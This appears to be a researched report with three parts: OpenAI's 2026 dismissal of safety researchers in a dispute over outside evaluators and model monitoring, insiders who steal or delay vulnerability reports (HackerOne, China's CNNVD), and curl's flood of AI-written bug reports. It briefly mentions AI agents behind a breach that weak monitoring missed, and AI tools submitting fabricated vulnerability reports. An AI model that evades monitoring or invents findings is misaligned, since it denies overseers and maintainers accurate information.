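Outsiders could not easily disprove it either. An executive can be right about a product and still mistreat a colleague, and a company can use a colleague's genuine complaint as a pretext. The evidence that would settle the matter is in a personnel file. Companies keep these files private partly to protect the people who complain, so even an employer with a strong case may be unable to publish the evidence.

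### The October 2026 dismissals

On October 1, 2026, the *Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR, one of the two outside investigators of the breach. Two days earlier, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord that committed developers to work with outside evaluators, as Koch (2026) points out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*.

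OpenAI said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). It also said its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct.

The researchers replied on October 8 with a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the letter's two main themes as the company's ability to monitor its advanced models and its work with outside safety organisations. The researchers denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to *The Information*, which had published an article on the subject on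 September 1. They feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or restricting auditors' access.

Each researcher gave a different account of the reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni says that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.
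- Wang says that the stated reason was access to an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she says that she later asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. According to Koch, she says she opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI responded the next day. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) quotes its statement that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". The company said its investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. It praised their willingness to challenge ideas and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. It did not identify the information involved. It also did not tell Forlini that the firings had any connection with METR, so its public account neither confirms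 nor refutes what Korbak says he heard in private.

An evaluator investigating a security breach needs to see information that the public cannot. The dispute with Korbak is therefore probably about which information he gave METR, how he gave it and with whose permission. None of those details are public.

### What came out after October 9

Later reports suggested that the investigation had reached beyond METR. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says OpenAI suspected the researchers of passing model designs to an outside expert through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) identifies the expert as Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set their chats with Greenblatt to delete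 messages automatically. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

Deleted messages are poor evidence for either side. Someone leaking secrets would want them to disappear, but so would someone who values privacy or fears a hostile employer. If the chats were innocent, the researchers have lost the best proof of it. Redwood was also the other outside investigator, which makes it harder for an outsider to guess which conversations with its staff OpenAI permitted, though it doesn't mean OpenAI approved all of them.

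Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on October 29. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups and oversight bodies. They wanted answers by November 13 and a promise that OpenAI would not fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

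The lawmakers' letter also cited a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, and OpenAI apparently did not act on the warning. OpenAI's August 31 reply to an earlier letter from Casar did not mention these warnings.

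Some evidence suggests that the two employees were right. OpenAI later replayed the breach with its new monitors, and Constantin reports that they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. The replay shows that closer monitoring could pick up signs of trouble well before the break-in, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI could have caught the agents in July, because the company built those monitors knowing what had happened. The executives who received the employees' report could suppress it without threatening them, by putting the schedule first.

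### The effect on the people who stay

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the fired researchers wrote in a letter that their former colleagues had become "afraid to speak". The researchers have an interest in saying so, and their letter is not a survey of the staff. But the firings could plausibly have had this effect whether or not OpenAI meant to punish the researchers for speaking out.

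Even if Korbak did break a sensible rule, a colleague who doesn't know which message or document broke it knows only that he talked to METR and then lost his job. The colleague could try to work out where the limit lies, but it is safer to tell METR less. Staff will then withhold some information that the company allows them to share and that METR needs. A vaguer public reason for a dismissal is therefore likely to discourage more legitimate conversations.

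The phone checks could have a similar effect. An employee who wants to consult a lawyer or contact a regulator would sensibly use a personal phone instead of a work computer. If employees expect the company to inspect that phone too, some will not contact either.

Financial pressure also remains. OpenAI gave up the power to cancel vested equity, but an employee who is fired still loses their salary and usually any unvested equity. Colleagues can roughly estimate what speaking up would cost them, but the benefit is harder to estimate, particularly if they know that executives dismissed the earlier warnings about monitoring.

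### Telling retaliation from enforcement

When a company fires a member of its safety staff soon after they complain, the timing is weak evidence of retaliation, because raising objections is part of their job. Suppose that nine in ten members of a safety team object to something in any three-month period, and that people who object are no more likely than others to break the rules on information. If the company fires someone purely for a breach, there is a 90% chance that the person objected in the previous three months. If it fires someone in retaliation for a recent objection, the chance is 100%. Learning of a recent objection therefore multiplies the odds of retaliation by only about 1.1 (100/90). In a department where one person in ten objects, it would multiply the odds by ten.

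Other evidence would be more useful, and most of it is in OpenAI's hands.

| Evidence | Would suggest enforcement | Would suggest retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for contact with METR | Korbak went beyond written limits | A manager had approved what he did |
| Information shared | Design details that the recipient did not need | Material about the incident, with secrets removed |
| Start of the investigation | A security alert, before any dispute | An order from someone the researchers had criticised |
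| Similar breaches by other staff | OpenAI fired them too | OpenAI gave them a warning |
| Wang's email access | She read several messages and told nobody | She opened one, reported it and had already asked IT to end her access |

How OpenAI treated other employees who committed similar breaches is probably the most revealing evidence. In a large company, many people send a file to the wrong address or keep access they no longer need. A manager who wants to get rid of a critic can look for such a lapse and cite it as the reason for the dismissal. An investigator who checked only whether the breach happened would miss this kind of retaliation.

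Wang's account should be the easiest to check. If her request to the IT department exists, it has a date, and the email system should have a record of what she opened and when. OpenAI could let an independent person see those records without revealing anything about its models.

### The case for confidentiality

OpenAI has good reasons to worry about insiders. In October the FBI arrested an employee whom it accuses of hiding a recording device in the company's executive conference room. Slashdot's *FBI Arrests Saudi OpenAI Employee For Planting Recording Device In Conference Room* (2026) quotes the FBI's director as saying the aim was to capture sensitive discussions of the company's "super intelligence technology". These are allegations, and the arrest cannot explain the dismissals because it came almost two weeks after news of them (Free Press Journal has the order wrong). But Goswami (2026),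 in *Saudi national arrested over alleged planting of recording device at OpenAI*, takes the speed of the arrest as a sign of how much is at stake for the government and the AI companies.

A security team usually sees what an employee did before it learns why. A spy and a conscientious researcher may both copy documents, avoid official procedures and delete their messages. If a company excused anyone who claimed to be acting for safety, spies would make the same claim. An employee also can't always judge how useful a piece of information would be to an attacker or rival who already has other pieces. Sharing it even with a trustworthy person creates another copy, perhaps on a less secure computer.

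Safety information can itself also be secret. *The Information* reported on a secret technique behind the Astra model and linked it to worries about monitoring. Explaining those worries in detail would mean explaining some of the design, so a rule that lets staff discuss risks but not trade secrets gives little guidance in such a case.

These arguments justify strict rules about where information may go and penalties for breaking them, but they are much weaker reasons for keeping the rules vague or refusing to tell a dismissed employee in writing what they did wrong. Tighter limits on talking to METR also would not have stopped someone from hiding a microphone.

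### Rules that could protect both interests

Written permission to talk to evaluators would remove much of the uncertainty. It could name the staff it covers, the subjects and documents they may discuss, and the messaging system they must use. That system should keep its records so that the company can check for leaks and an employee like Korbak can show that a disputed message was within the limits.

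The company could write the permission too narrowly. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) raised a similar worry in September about the limits on the Hugging Face audit. The evaluator should therefore have to agree to the terms, and the company should not be able to tighten them during an investigation. Employees may also be reluctant to criticise their managers on a system those managers can read.

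Staff therefore also need a named recipient outside the company whom they can approach without permission. This could be a regulator or an independent body, as the "Right to Warn" signatories proposed, if it can store secrets safely. An employee worried about the Astra technique could then explain it in full to someone who can assess the risk. OpenAI could still fire an employee who gave the same details to a journalist or a friend.

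It is hard to decide when an employee may go public if an outside recipient does nothing about a concern. The signatories wanted protection for public disclosure once other processes had failed, but employees and companies will disagree about when that has happened. A deadline, like those in vulnerability disclosure, would be clearer than leaving the decision to the employee. After the deadline, the employee could be free to say publicly that the concern exists and that the recipient has not acted on it, while keeping technical details confidential.

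Neither rule would have resolved all four of the 2026 dismissals. Permission to talk to METR might have helped Korbak, and perhaps Balesni if it had covered other safety organisations. It would have made no difference to Wang, whose case concerns an email account, or to the executive whom OpenAI accused of discrimination. Resolving those two cases would require the company to give its reasons in writing at the time of the dismissal and let an independent reviewer see the evidence. The reviewer could publish a conclusion without disclosing the personnel files or the secrets. The researchers addressed their letter to three bodies that all belong to OpenAI, so a finding from any of them would be unlikely to persuade people who already distrust the company.

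## Vulnerability reports stolen or delayed by the people handling them

The people who receive a report can steal it or hold it back, and the reporter may never find out. Unlike OpenAI's power over its safety researchers, this power doesn't come from employing the reporter. The best-documented cases come from software security. In 2022, an employee of a bug bounty company resubmitted other people's reports for money. A Chinese intelligence service runs a national vulnerability database that published some serious vulnerabilities weeks or months late.

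### The HackerOne insider

HackerOne runs bug bounties for other companies, and its staff check researchers' reports. An employee who joined on April 4, 2022 triaged reports for many of these customers, according to TechTarget's *HackerOne incident raises concerns for insider threats*. The job involved reading private vulnerability reports, including ones about flaws that customers had not yet fixed. When a critic suggested that HackerOne gave too many staff access to its database, its founder Alex Rice replied that this access was "central to the individual's daily job responsibilities", according to The Stack (2022).

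The employee copied researchers' reports, contacted the affected customers outside the platform under the name "rzlr" and asked for payment. Dark Reading's *HackerOne Employee Fired for Stealing and Selling Bug Reports for Personal Gain* (2022) adds that the employee collected a handful of bounties through a fictitious HackerOne account. Cimpanu (2022) writes in *HackerOne discloses malicious insider incident, and nobody's surprised* that seven companies paid, but HackerOne gives seven as the number of customers the employee contacted.

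On June 22, a customer complained to HackerOne about an intimidating message describing a vulnerability very similar to one a researcher had already reported through the platform. Researchers often find the same bug independently, so a duplicate proves little, but this customer gave detailed reasons for doubting it was a coincidence.

HackerOne considered a break-in and a misconfigured system as possible causes, then checked its access logs. Only one employee had opened every report that customers suspected had been resubmitted. If each reviewer had opened a random tenth of all reports, an innocent reviewer would have a one in ten chance of having opened one suspicious report, but only a one in ten million chance of having opened seven. Real reviewers' work overlaps more than this, so the investigators also needed other evidence. Payment companies confirmed that the bounties had gone to a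 bank account connected with the employee, and network traffic linked the fictitious account to the employee's own account.

HackerOne identified a suspect within 11 hours of the complaint, cut off the employee's access on June 23 and fired them on June 30. Before the incident became public, a Twitter account named rzlr accused HackerOne of making "baseless claims" and hinted at wrongdoing inside the company. The Stack could not see the report that the account cited as evidence.

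The software company Sage told The Stack that the same person had contacted it earlier, on May 9. Sage directed them to HackerOne, where their report turned out to be a duplicate, and refused to pay. A single duplicate did not seem unusual, and the employee kept their access for another month.

Cimpanu also describes claims from researchers, beginning in 2019, that HackerOne's reviewers dismissed their reports as unimportant and that the researchers then found someone had already sent the same bug to other companies. Nobody published proof, and the 2022 case does not show that the older claims were true. The researchers could not check because HackerOne held the access logs.

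After the incident, HackerOne improved its logging and the separation of its data. It also promised more staff to deal with insider threats and looked for better ways to screen recruits, since its background, criminal-record and reference checks had not screened out this employee. According to Slashdot's *How Bug Bounty Platform HackerOne Handled Its Own 'Internal Threat' Actor* (2022), it planned further simulated insider attacks and was investing in software to flag unusual access to reports. The flagging software is probably the most useful of these changes, because HackerOne had quickly identified the employee from its existing logs, but only after a customer told it which reports to look at.

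The scheme was also unusually easy to expose, because the employee sent stolen reports to the companies that already had the originals. Andrew Braunberg, an analyst quoted by TechTarget, said an employee who passed vulnerabilities to attackers might have been harder to catch. HackerOne found no evidence that this employee had done so.

### Late entries in China's vulnerability database

The China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security (CNNVD) publishes warnings about software vulnerabilities. An office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, runs it. The ministry can therefore either warn the public about a vulnerability or keep it secret and use it to break into computers.

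In November 2017, the security company Recorded Future compared China's vulnerability database, CNNVD, with the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which a civilian agency runs. *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* found that CNNVD was usually faster, listing vulnerabilities on average 13 days after they became public, compared with 33 days for the NVD. The US staff waited for voluntary submissions, while the Chinese staff gathered information from across the web.

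The company then looked for exceptions among 17,940 vulnerabilities that both databases had listed over two years. It found 268 that appeared in the US database within about a week but took more than 28 days to appear in the Chinese one. About 43% of these were high-severity, compared with about a third of all vulnerabilities. This difference is weak evidence of interference, because the US staff give priority to severe vulnerabilities, so a sample chosen for fast US publication would contain more of them even without interference.

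Comparing vulnerabilities that a vendor announced on the same day gives better evidence. Cisco announced a group of them on April 5, 2017, and the US database listed them all within two days. The Chinese database listed the low-severity ones after 42 days and the more serious ones after 148. A group of Microsoft vulnerabilities followed the same pattern, with delays of 36 and 57 days. An office that was merely overworked would more likely have dealt with the serious ones first.

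One of the Microsoft vulnerabilities, in Office, became public on April 11, 2017 but did not appear in the Chinese database until June 7. In late April, researchers reported that a suspected Chinese hacking group had been using it against analysts at Russian and Central Asian financial firms. The longest delay, 236 days, was for software preinstalled on Android phones that sent users' text messages and contacts to a server in China. Both problems were already public elsewhere, so the delays mainly harmed people who relied on the Chinese database for warnings.

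Recorded Future also examined 32 vulnerabilities exploited by malware that Chinese state-linked hackers used. The US database listed 31 of them first. The Chinese database was first for 43% of vulnerabilities in general, so Recorded Future would have expected it to be first for about 13 of these rather than one. But most delays were short, and 30 of the 32 appeared in the Chinese database within six days.

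The company's own comparison group further weakens this finding. Of 13 vulnerabilities exploited by hackers linked to the US National Security Agency, the US database was first to list 11. The Chinese database was therefore first for three of the 45 vulnerabilities in the two groups. If those three were distributed at random across both groups, at most one would be in the Chinese hackers' group about 20% of the time. The US staff may simply move fast on any vulnerability that serious attackers use.

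Recorded Future concluded that the ministry probably assessed serious vulnerabilities for use in hacking before publishing them. The delays, especially those within the Cisco and Microsoft groups, fit that explanation but cannot show what anyone did with a vulnerability before it was published.

### How the publication dates changed

Recorded Future's *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence* reports that when the company checked the database again in February 2018, someone had changed the original publication dates of 267 of the 268 late entries. The new dates were 57 days earlier on average and were close to or before the US dates. Screenshots from October 2017 and February 2018 show that the date for the Office vulnerability changed from June 7 to April 13.

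The company also found 75 newer late entries, first published between September 13 and November 16, 2017. Someone had backdated 72 of those. A sample of ordinary entries had not changed. Recorded Future had described its method but had not published the full list of 268, so whoever altered the dates must have searched the database for late entries in much the same way.

This is strong evidence that someone set out to hide the delays. Recorded Future treats the changes as tacit confirmation that the ministry was evaluating vulnerabilities for its own operations, but an office embarrassed by its slowness might have hidden the delays too. Neither study quotes an explanation from the database's operators. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) adds that the ministry removed historical data from the website after the first study appeared.

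False dates can also shift blame onto victims. Recorded Future gives the example of a company hacked through the Office vulnerability on May 15, 2017. If the company relied on the Chinese database, it had received no warning, but an investigator reading the altered entry would think it had ignored a warning for a month.

The comparison worked because both databases listed the same vulnerabilities under the same CVE numbers. With only the Chinese dates, a researcher could not have known whether a late entry reflected a holiday, a staff shortage or a vulnerability that was hard to analyse. The US dates showed how quickly another organisation had published the same information. Because the Chinese operators could not edit the US database or Recorded Future's screenshots, those records exposed the changes they made to their own dates.

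This method cannot reveal a vulnerability reported only to the Chinese database if its operators never publish it. It also requires the second database to publish reasonably promptly, and the US one has had a growing backlog since 2024. A more recent comparison by Edwards, in *Red Vulns Rising*, found that 84% of CNNVD entries appeared within a week of the corresponding CVE. Edwards thinks the evidence currently suggests a publishing strategy meant to protect the Chinese public, but also found plainly wrong dates and no easily accessible record of changes, so an outsider cannot tell how many of those entries really appeared on time.

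### China's 48-hour reporting rule

In July 2021, three Chinese government bodies issued a rule that gave the state earlier access to vulnerabilities. Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, summarise its main requirements, which took effect on September 1 that year:

- Companies must report vulnerabilities in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days.
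- Researchers may not publish a vulnerability before the maker acts to fix it. If they think the public needs to know sooner, they must consult the maker and report to two ministries, which decide on publication.
- Researchers may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

The rule's official aim, according to The Hacker News (2021), is to standardise how people find, report, repair and publish vulnerabilities, and to prevent security risks. It bans anyone from using vulnerabilities to endanger network security. Some of its requirements would also help honest reporters. Companies must keep a channel open for reports, keep records of the reports they receive for at least six months, fix problems promptly and warn their customers.

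Cary and Del Rosso found that the industry ministry must share the reports with the police ministry and with China's national computer emergency centre. The centre's partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security and a known military contractor. In an interview with The Record, Cary compared this to a hypothetical American law that would require reports to CISA and have the CIA and the National Security Agency work with CISA on the database. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states that the Ministry of State Security exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the government.

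The public evidence for that is mostly indirect. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state-linked groups were using more previously unknown vulnerabilities, and it thought the rule was a likely cause, but it had less than a year of data. The effect on publication is clearer. The emergency centre's database used to list a few hundred vulnerabilities in industrial control systems a year, but in 2022 it listed ten. Cary and Del Rosso also know of a foreign company that obeyed the rule by reporting its own vulnerabilities. The company received fewer reports from China than before, and the ministry did not pass on any vulnerabilities that others had found in its products.

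The rule also weakens two protections against a recipient who steals or delays a report. A researcher in China cannot send a copy to a foreign coordinator, and cannot threaten to publish if the maker does nothing.

### Microsoft's early warnings to security firms

Since 2008, Microsoft has also shared vulnerabilities with security firms before releasing patches, through its Active Protections Program, so that the firms can prepare defences for their customers. Most firms get 24 hours' notice and a smaller group gets up to two weeks, according to The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025). In July 2025, Microsoft began investigating whether one of the firms had leaked a warning about SharePoint, its document-sharing software.

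The timing of the attacks was suspicious. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* (2025) reports that the programme's members received notices on June 24, July 3 and July 7. Attacks began by July 7, and Microsoft released its patch the next day. The patch did not fully fix the problem, and attackers eventually compromised more than 400 systems. Microsoft blamed hackers linked to China, which denied involvement. Microsoft had already expelled a Chinese member in 2012 for leaking code (Red Hot Cyber, 2025). But a researcher had demonstrated the flaw at a hacking contest in May, so attackers might have learned of it or found it some other way.

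In August, Microsoft stopped sending some members proof-of-concept code, which shows how to exploit a vulnerability. The change covers firms in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, including China (Paganini, 2025, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*). These firms now get a general written description at the same time as the patch, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*. When Microsoft announced the change, its review was still open and it had not said whether anyone had leaked the warning.

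The restriction makes sense even if there was no leak. Information that Microsoft gave a Chinese member could reach an intelligence service through the member's compliance with Chinese law. Under the new terms, the member has much less to pass on, but honest firms in those countries also have less time to protect their customers.

### Limiting access and checking the logs

Limiting access reduces how much one person can steal. A platform could show triagers only the reports assigned to them and remove access once they finish. But someone has to read the full report to judge it, so a corrupt reviewer can always steal something. Tighter limits might have reduced the number of victims at HackerOne, but could not have prevented the scheme.

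Access logs help identify a thief, but reviewers should not be able to edit them, and someone outside the triage team should check them. Someone should also check reviewers' decisions, because a reviewer can suppress a report by opening it as usual and marking it as a duplicate, which would not look wrong in the access log. A second reviewer could re-examine a random sample of rejected reports. If they re-examine one in ten, a reviewer who wrongly rejects 20 reports has about an 88% chance of having at least one checked, but the chance is only 10% for a reviewer who suppresses a single report.

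### Sending reports to a second recipient

A reporter who sends the same report to two independent organisations creates two records of its contents and date. If the first organisation denies receiving the report or changes the date, the second can show otherwise. The second can also ask the first what happened to the report. For a flaw in an AI model, the reporter could write to both the developer and an outside coordinator such as CERT/CC.

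The drawback of sending a report to two organisations is that people at either one could leak it. For a dangerous flaw, the second organisation could at first receive only a summary or a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the report. The hash does not reveal the report's contents, but anyone who later sees the full report can recompute the hash to confirm that the text has not changed. Withholding the full report makes a leak less likely, but an organisation that holds only a hash cannot judge how urgent the problem is.

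### Deadlines and early public notice

Disclosure deadlines protect against a receiver who does nothing. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, normally gives a vendor 90 days to release a fix and publishes the details if the vendor misses the deadline. When a vendor meets the deadline, Project Zero waits 30 days after the fix before publishing, so that users have time to install it.

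Outsiders would not normally know that a report existed until the deadline. In July 2025, Google's Project Zero began a trial in which it announces each report within about a week of sending it. The notice gives the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Google mainly wanted to help companies that build other firms' software into their own products, since these companies are often slow to pass fixes on to users. The notice also makes suppression harder, because customers and journalists can ask the vendor about the report before the deadline.

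An early notice might tell attackers which product to examine. That could be a useful hint if the product is a small tool with few features, but it gives away very little about a large product such as an operating system. Users also can't do much with the notice except ask questions, since it doesn't tell them how to protect themselves.

AI companies could adopt early notices more easily than fixed deadlines for publishing details, since publishing a working method for exploiting a flaw that nobody can yet fix could do more harm than the delay. A researcher could publish a notice that a developer received a report about a certain model on a certain date, which carries much less risk because it leaves out the dangerous details.

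### If the whole receiving organisation is compromised

HackerOne's managers wanted to catch the thief. Internal controls would not have helped if the managers had been involved, or if they had worked for an agency with its own uses for the reports.

| Protection | Against one corrupt employee | Against a compromised organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access | Reduces what the employee can steal | Fails, because managers decide who has access |
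| Logs that another team checks | Help to identify the employee | Fail, unless an outsider holds a copy and can inspect it |
| Second recipient | Has a record that the employee cannot alter | Works if the recipient is independent |
| Disclosure deadline | Limits how long the employee can bury a report | Works if the reporter is free to publish |
| Early public notice | Alerts the employee's managers and the public | Works if the reporter is free to publish |

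The last three protections still work because they depend on people the receiving organisation does not control. A government that controls the receiver can also remove these protections by law, as China's rule largely does for researchers in China. An AI company could do much the same on a smaller scale with the kind of non-disclosure agreement that CISA warns against.

None of these measures stops a compromised receiver from using a vulnerability as soon as it reads the report. With a 90-day deadline, it could have three months to do so. A shorter deadline would reduce that time but also give an honest company less time to write and test a fix. Waiting is harder to justify if attackers are already using the vulnerability, and Project Zero allows vendors only seven days in such cases.

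## The curl project's flood of vulnerability reports

A disclosure deadline puts pressure on a company that has not acted on a report, but it does not help a team that wants to deal with every report and cannot keep up. The maintainers of curl, the file-transfer tool, have been in that position since 2025. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, has described the flood on his blog and in his newsletter, *Daniel's week*. Most of the early reports were false. Later most were accurate, and the team found the accurate ones harder to manage.

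### A bounty run by seven people

Phones, cars, televisions and games consoles contain curl. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) puts the number of installations at perhaps 30 billion. No company owns the project. Support contracts pay for some maintainers, including Stenberg, to work on it full time, but much open-source work is voluntary.

A security team of seven handles curl's vulnerability reports. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes the team's routine in September 2025, when three or four reports a week arrived through HackerOne. Someone usually replied within an hour. The team then took a few hours to several days to decide whether a report described a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or neither. For each confirmed vulnerability, it wrote a fix and a public advisory and assigned a CVE number, a standard identifier for the flaw. The project normally releases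 a new version every eight weeks and publishes the advisories on the same day.

The bounty began in April 2019. By the time it closed, Stenberg counted 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. A low-severity flaw earned $500 and a critical one up to $10,000. Stenberg thought this was why every reporter claimed to have found a critical flaw.

### False reports and the end of payments

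Chatbots removed most of the effort that had deterred people with nothing to report. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covers a talk in which Stenberg estimated that one report in six used to describe a real security flaw, but only one in 20 or 30 did by early 2026.

One report from May 2025 described an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that carries web pages. It included fake output from a debugging tool and blamed a function that did not exist in curl. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on it.

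By December, security reports were taking up much of his working week. *Daniel's week* for December 20, 2025 lists 12 submissions through HackerOne, none of them a confirmed vulnerability. The following week's issue mentions a 736-line report. In January, seven reports arrived within 16 hours. Some described real bugs, but the team concluded that none was a vulnerability. According to the January 16 issue, the project had already received 20 submissions in 2026.

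The team had already tried to discourage false reports while keeping the bounty. It asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. It banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Stenberg also ridiculed them in public, which he says worked to some degree. One complained that Stenberg had ruined their professional life. He thought this was an exaggeration, because he knew only the person's alias, but he accepted that the author of a bad report might be a teenager who had made one mistake. Ridicule may also deter beginners who have found a real vulnerability, because they can see how the project treats people who are wrong.

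At the end of January, curl stopped paying for reports in order to remove the incentive to send badly researched ones, whether or not AI had written them. Stenberg hoped people would still report real vulnerabilities without being paid.

### A month on GitHub

The project left HackerOne at the same time and asked people to report through GitHub, the site that hosts its code. The team assumed GitHub's system would be good enough because so many other projects used it. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg called the move a mistake and listed 15 faults. GitHub emailed the full text of every report and the team could not turn this off, so a secret vulnerability could leak through somebody's inbox. The team also could not publish invalid reports, label the AI-written ones or write notes hidden from the reporter. Email was no better, because the team could not easily keep track of many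 cases at once.

On March 1, curl returned to HackerOne without restoring the bounty. The table gives the counts for periods for which Stenberg recorded both submissions and confirmed vulnerabilities.

| Period | Channel | Reports | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week to December 13, 2025 | HackerOne, with a bounty | 6 | 1 |
| Week to December 20 | HackerOne, with a bounty | 12 | 0 |
| Week to December 27 | HackerOne, with a bounty | 9 | 1 |
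| February 2026 | GitHub, no bounty | 8 in the month | 1 |
| Week to April 11 | HackerOne, no bounty | 7 | 1 |

Reports fell from about nine a week in December to two a week in February. The change of address probably explains much of that fall. According to the newsletter of February 27, new reports arrived at once after the return to HackerOne, as if people had been waiting for the old inbox to reopen. If the loss of the bounty had caused most of the fall, the number should have stayed low. Stenberg himself wrote on February 4 that ending the payments "may not make much difference", and an audience member at his talk said that a project that had never offered a bounty had seen a 600% increase in reports.

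People kept reporting real vulnerabilities in the months after the bounty ended. This is only weak evidence that researchers don't need to be paid, because AI tools were making vulnerabilities much easier to find, so more people could look for them without a reward.

### More reports, and better ones

By April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the team was confirming 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024, before the flood of AI-written reports. Stenberg titled an April post about this period *High-Quality Chaos*. On April 18 he put the average at one report every 20 hours, and by late May there was more than one a day. In *ignore the slop* (October 2026), he wrote that AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months. Made-up reports had almost disappeared. When the team banned someone over one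 in August, it was unusual enough for Stenberg to remark on it.

Better AI tools are the most likely reason for the improvement. In mid-December 2025, before the bounty ended, curl had three vulnerabilities waiting for publication, and AI tools had found all three. When Stenberg asked other maintainers whether they had noticed the same change, people from more than 25 projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, said they had. The poll was informal, but curl's payment policy can hardly have improved the reports Firefox received. The improvement also fits the rise in valid AI reports that Liu and colleagues measured. Ending the bounty may have driven away some careless senders, but nobody can separate that effect from the improvement in the tools.

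### Why accurate reports took more work

A false report takes up time only until someone disproves it. In the HTTP/3 case, searching the code for the missing function would have been enough. Most of the work on an accurate report comes after it is confirmed, when the team has to judge how serious the flaw is, fix it, find out when it entered the code, write the advisory, and discuss all of this with the reporter and each other.

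Each issue takes hours to days of work, and better reports take longer, according to Stenberg's slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The fix is usually quick, but deciding whether a bug matters to security is slow, because AI tools are good at finding bugs and still weak at judging whether an attacker could use them. About 43% of curl's reports earlier in 2026 described ordinary bugs. Adding the 15% to 16% that described vulnerabilities, nearly 60% of reports gave the team something to fix.

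Duplicate reports add to the team's work. Several people run similar tools on the same code, find the same flaw and each send a long, detailed report. The team has to understand each report well enough to recognize it as a duplicate before discarding it.

Suppose each report takes four hours of one person's time. One report every 20 hours would then take about 34 hours a week, nearly a full-time job. Ten reports a day, which curl briefly received in October, would take 280 hours a week, or full-time work for all seven members of the security team.

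Stenberg's slides also quote an example from the software security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing the findings at half an hour each, without fixing anything, would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

The security reports also kept Stenberg from reviewing contributors' changes, and he apologised to them for this in early June. He was used to working 50 hours a week, but he was now working more than ever, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

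Some defences against false reports would do little to limit accurate ones. A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 for each report and paying $20 for each bug that proved real. A sender would break even if half of their reports were right. People who sent fabricated reports would lose money. But at the 2026 rate, when about 59% of reports described a vulnerability or a bug, senders would make an average of $1.80 per report. The scheme would have reduced the flood of 2025 but might have encouraged the one that followed.

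### Why curl could not ignore minor flaws

Nearly all the vulnerabilities reported in curl are minor. The project rates each one low, medium, high or critical. When one rated high arrived in autumn 2026, the project had published only two others with that rating since 2021, and none rated critical. The team discussed dismissing every low-severity report but decided against it because the CVE system has an appeals process. If curl refuses to assign a CVE number to a real vulnerability, the reporter can ask someone else to do it, and the team has to deal with the flaw anyway.

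The project can refuse to give a CVE number to a flaw it thinks poses no practical risk, but even this takes work. Stenberg (2026), in *a CVE dispute*, describes a bug in how curl checked whether a website's security certificate matched its address. The bug affected only addresses that began with a dot, which the internet's naming system does not allow, and an attacker would also have needed to arrange several other unlikely conditions. The team fixed it on December 8, 2025 but decided it did not deserve a CVE number. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that settles such disputes. MITRE first contacted curl in February 2026, asked for its reasons again in May and June, and accepted them on June 24, more than six months after the fix.

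Giving in would have been easier for curl, but it would have made work for security teams around the world, who check each new CVE to see whether they run the affected version and need to update it. Stenberg argues that a project should not cause that work for a flaw that will never hurt anyone.

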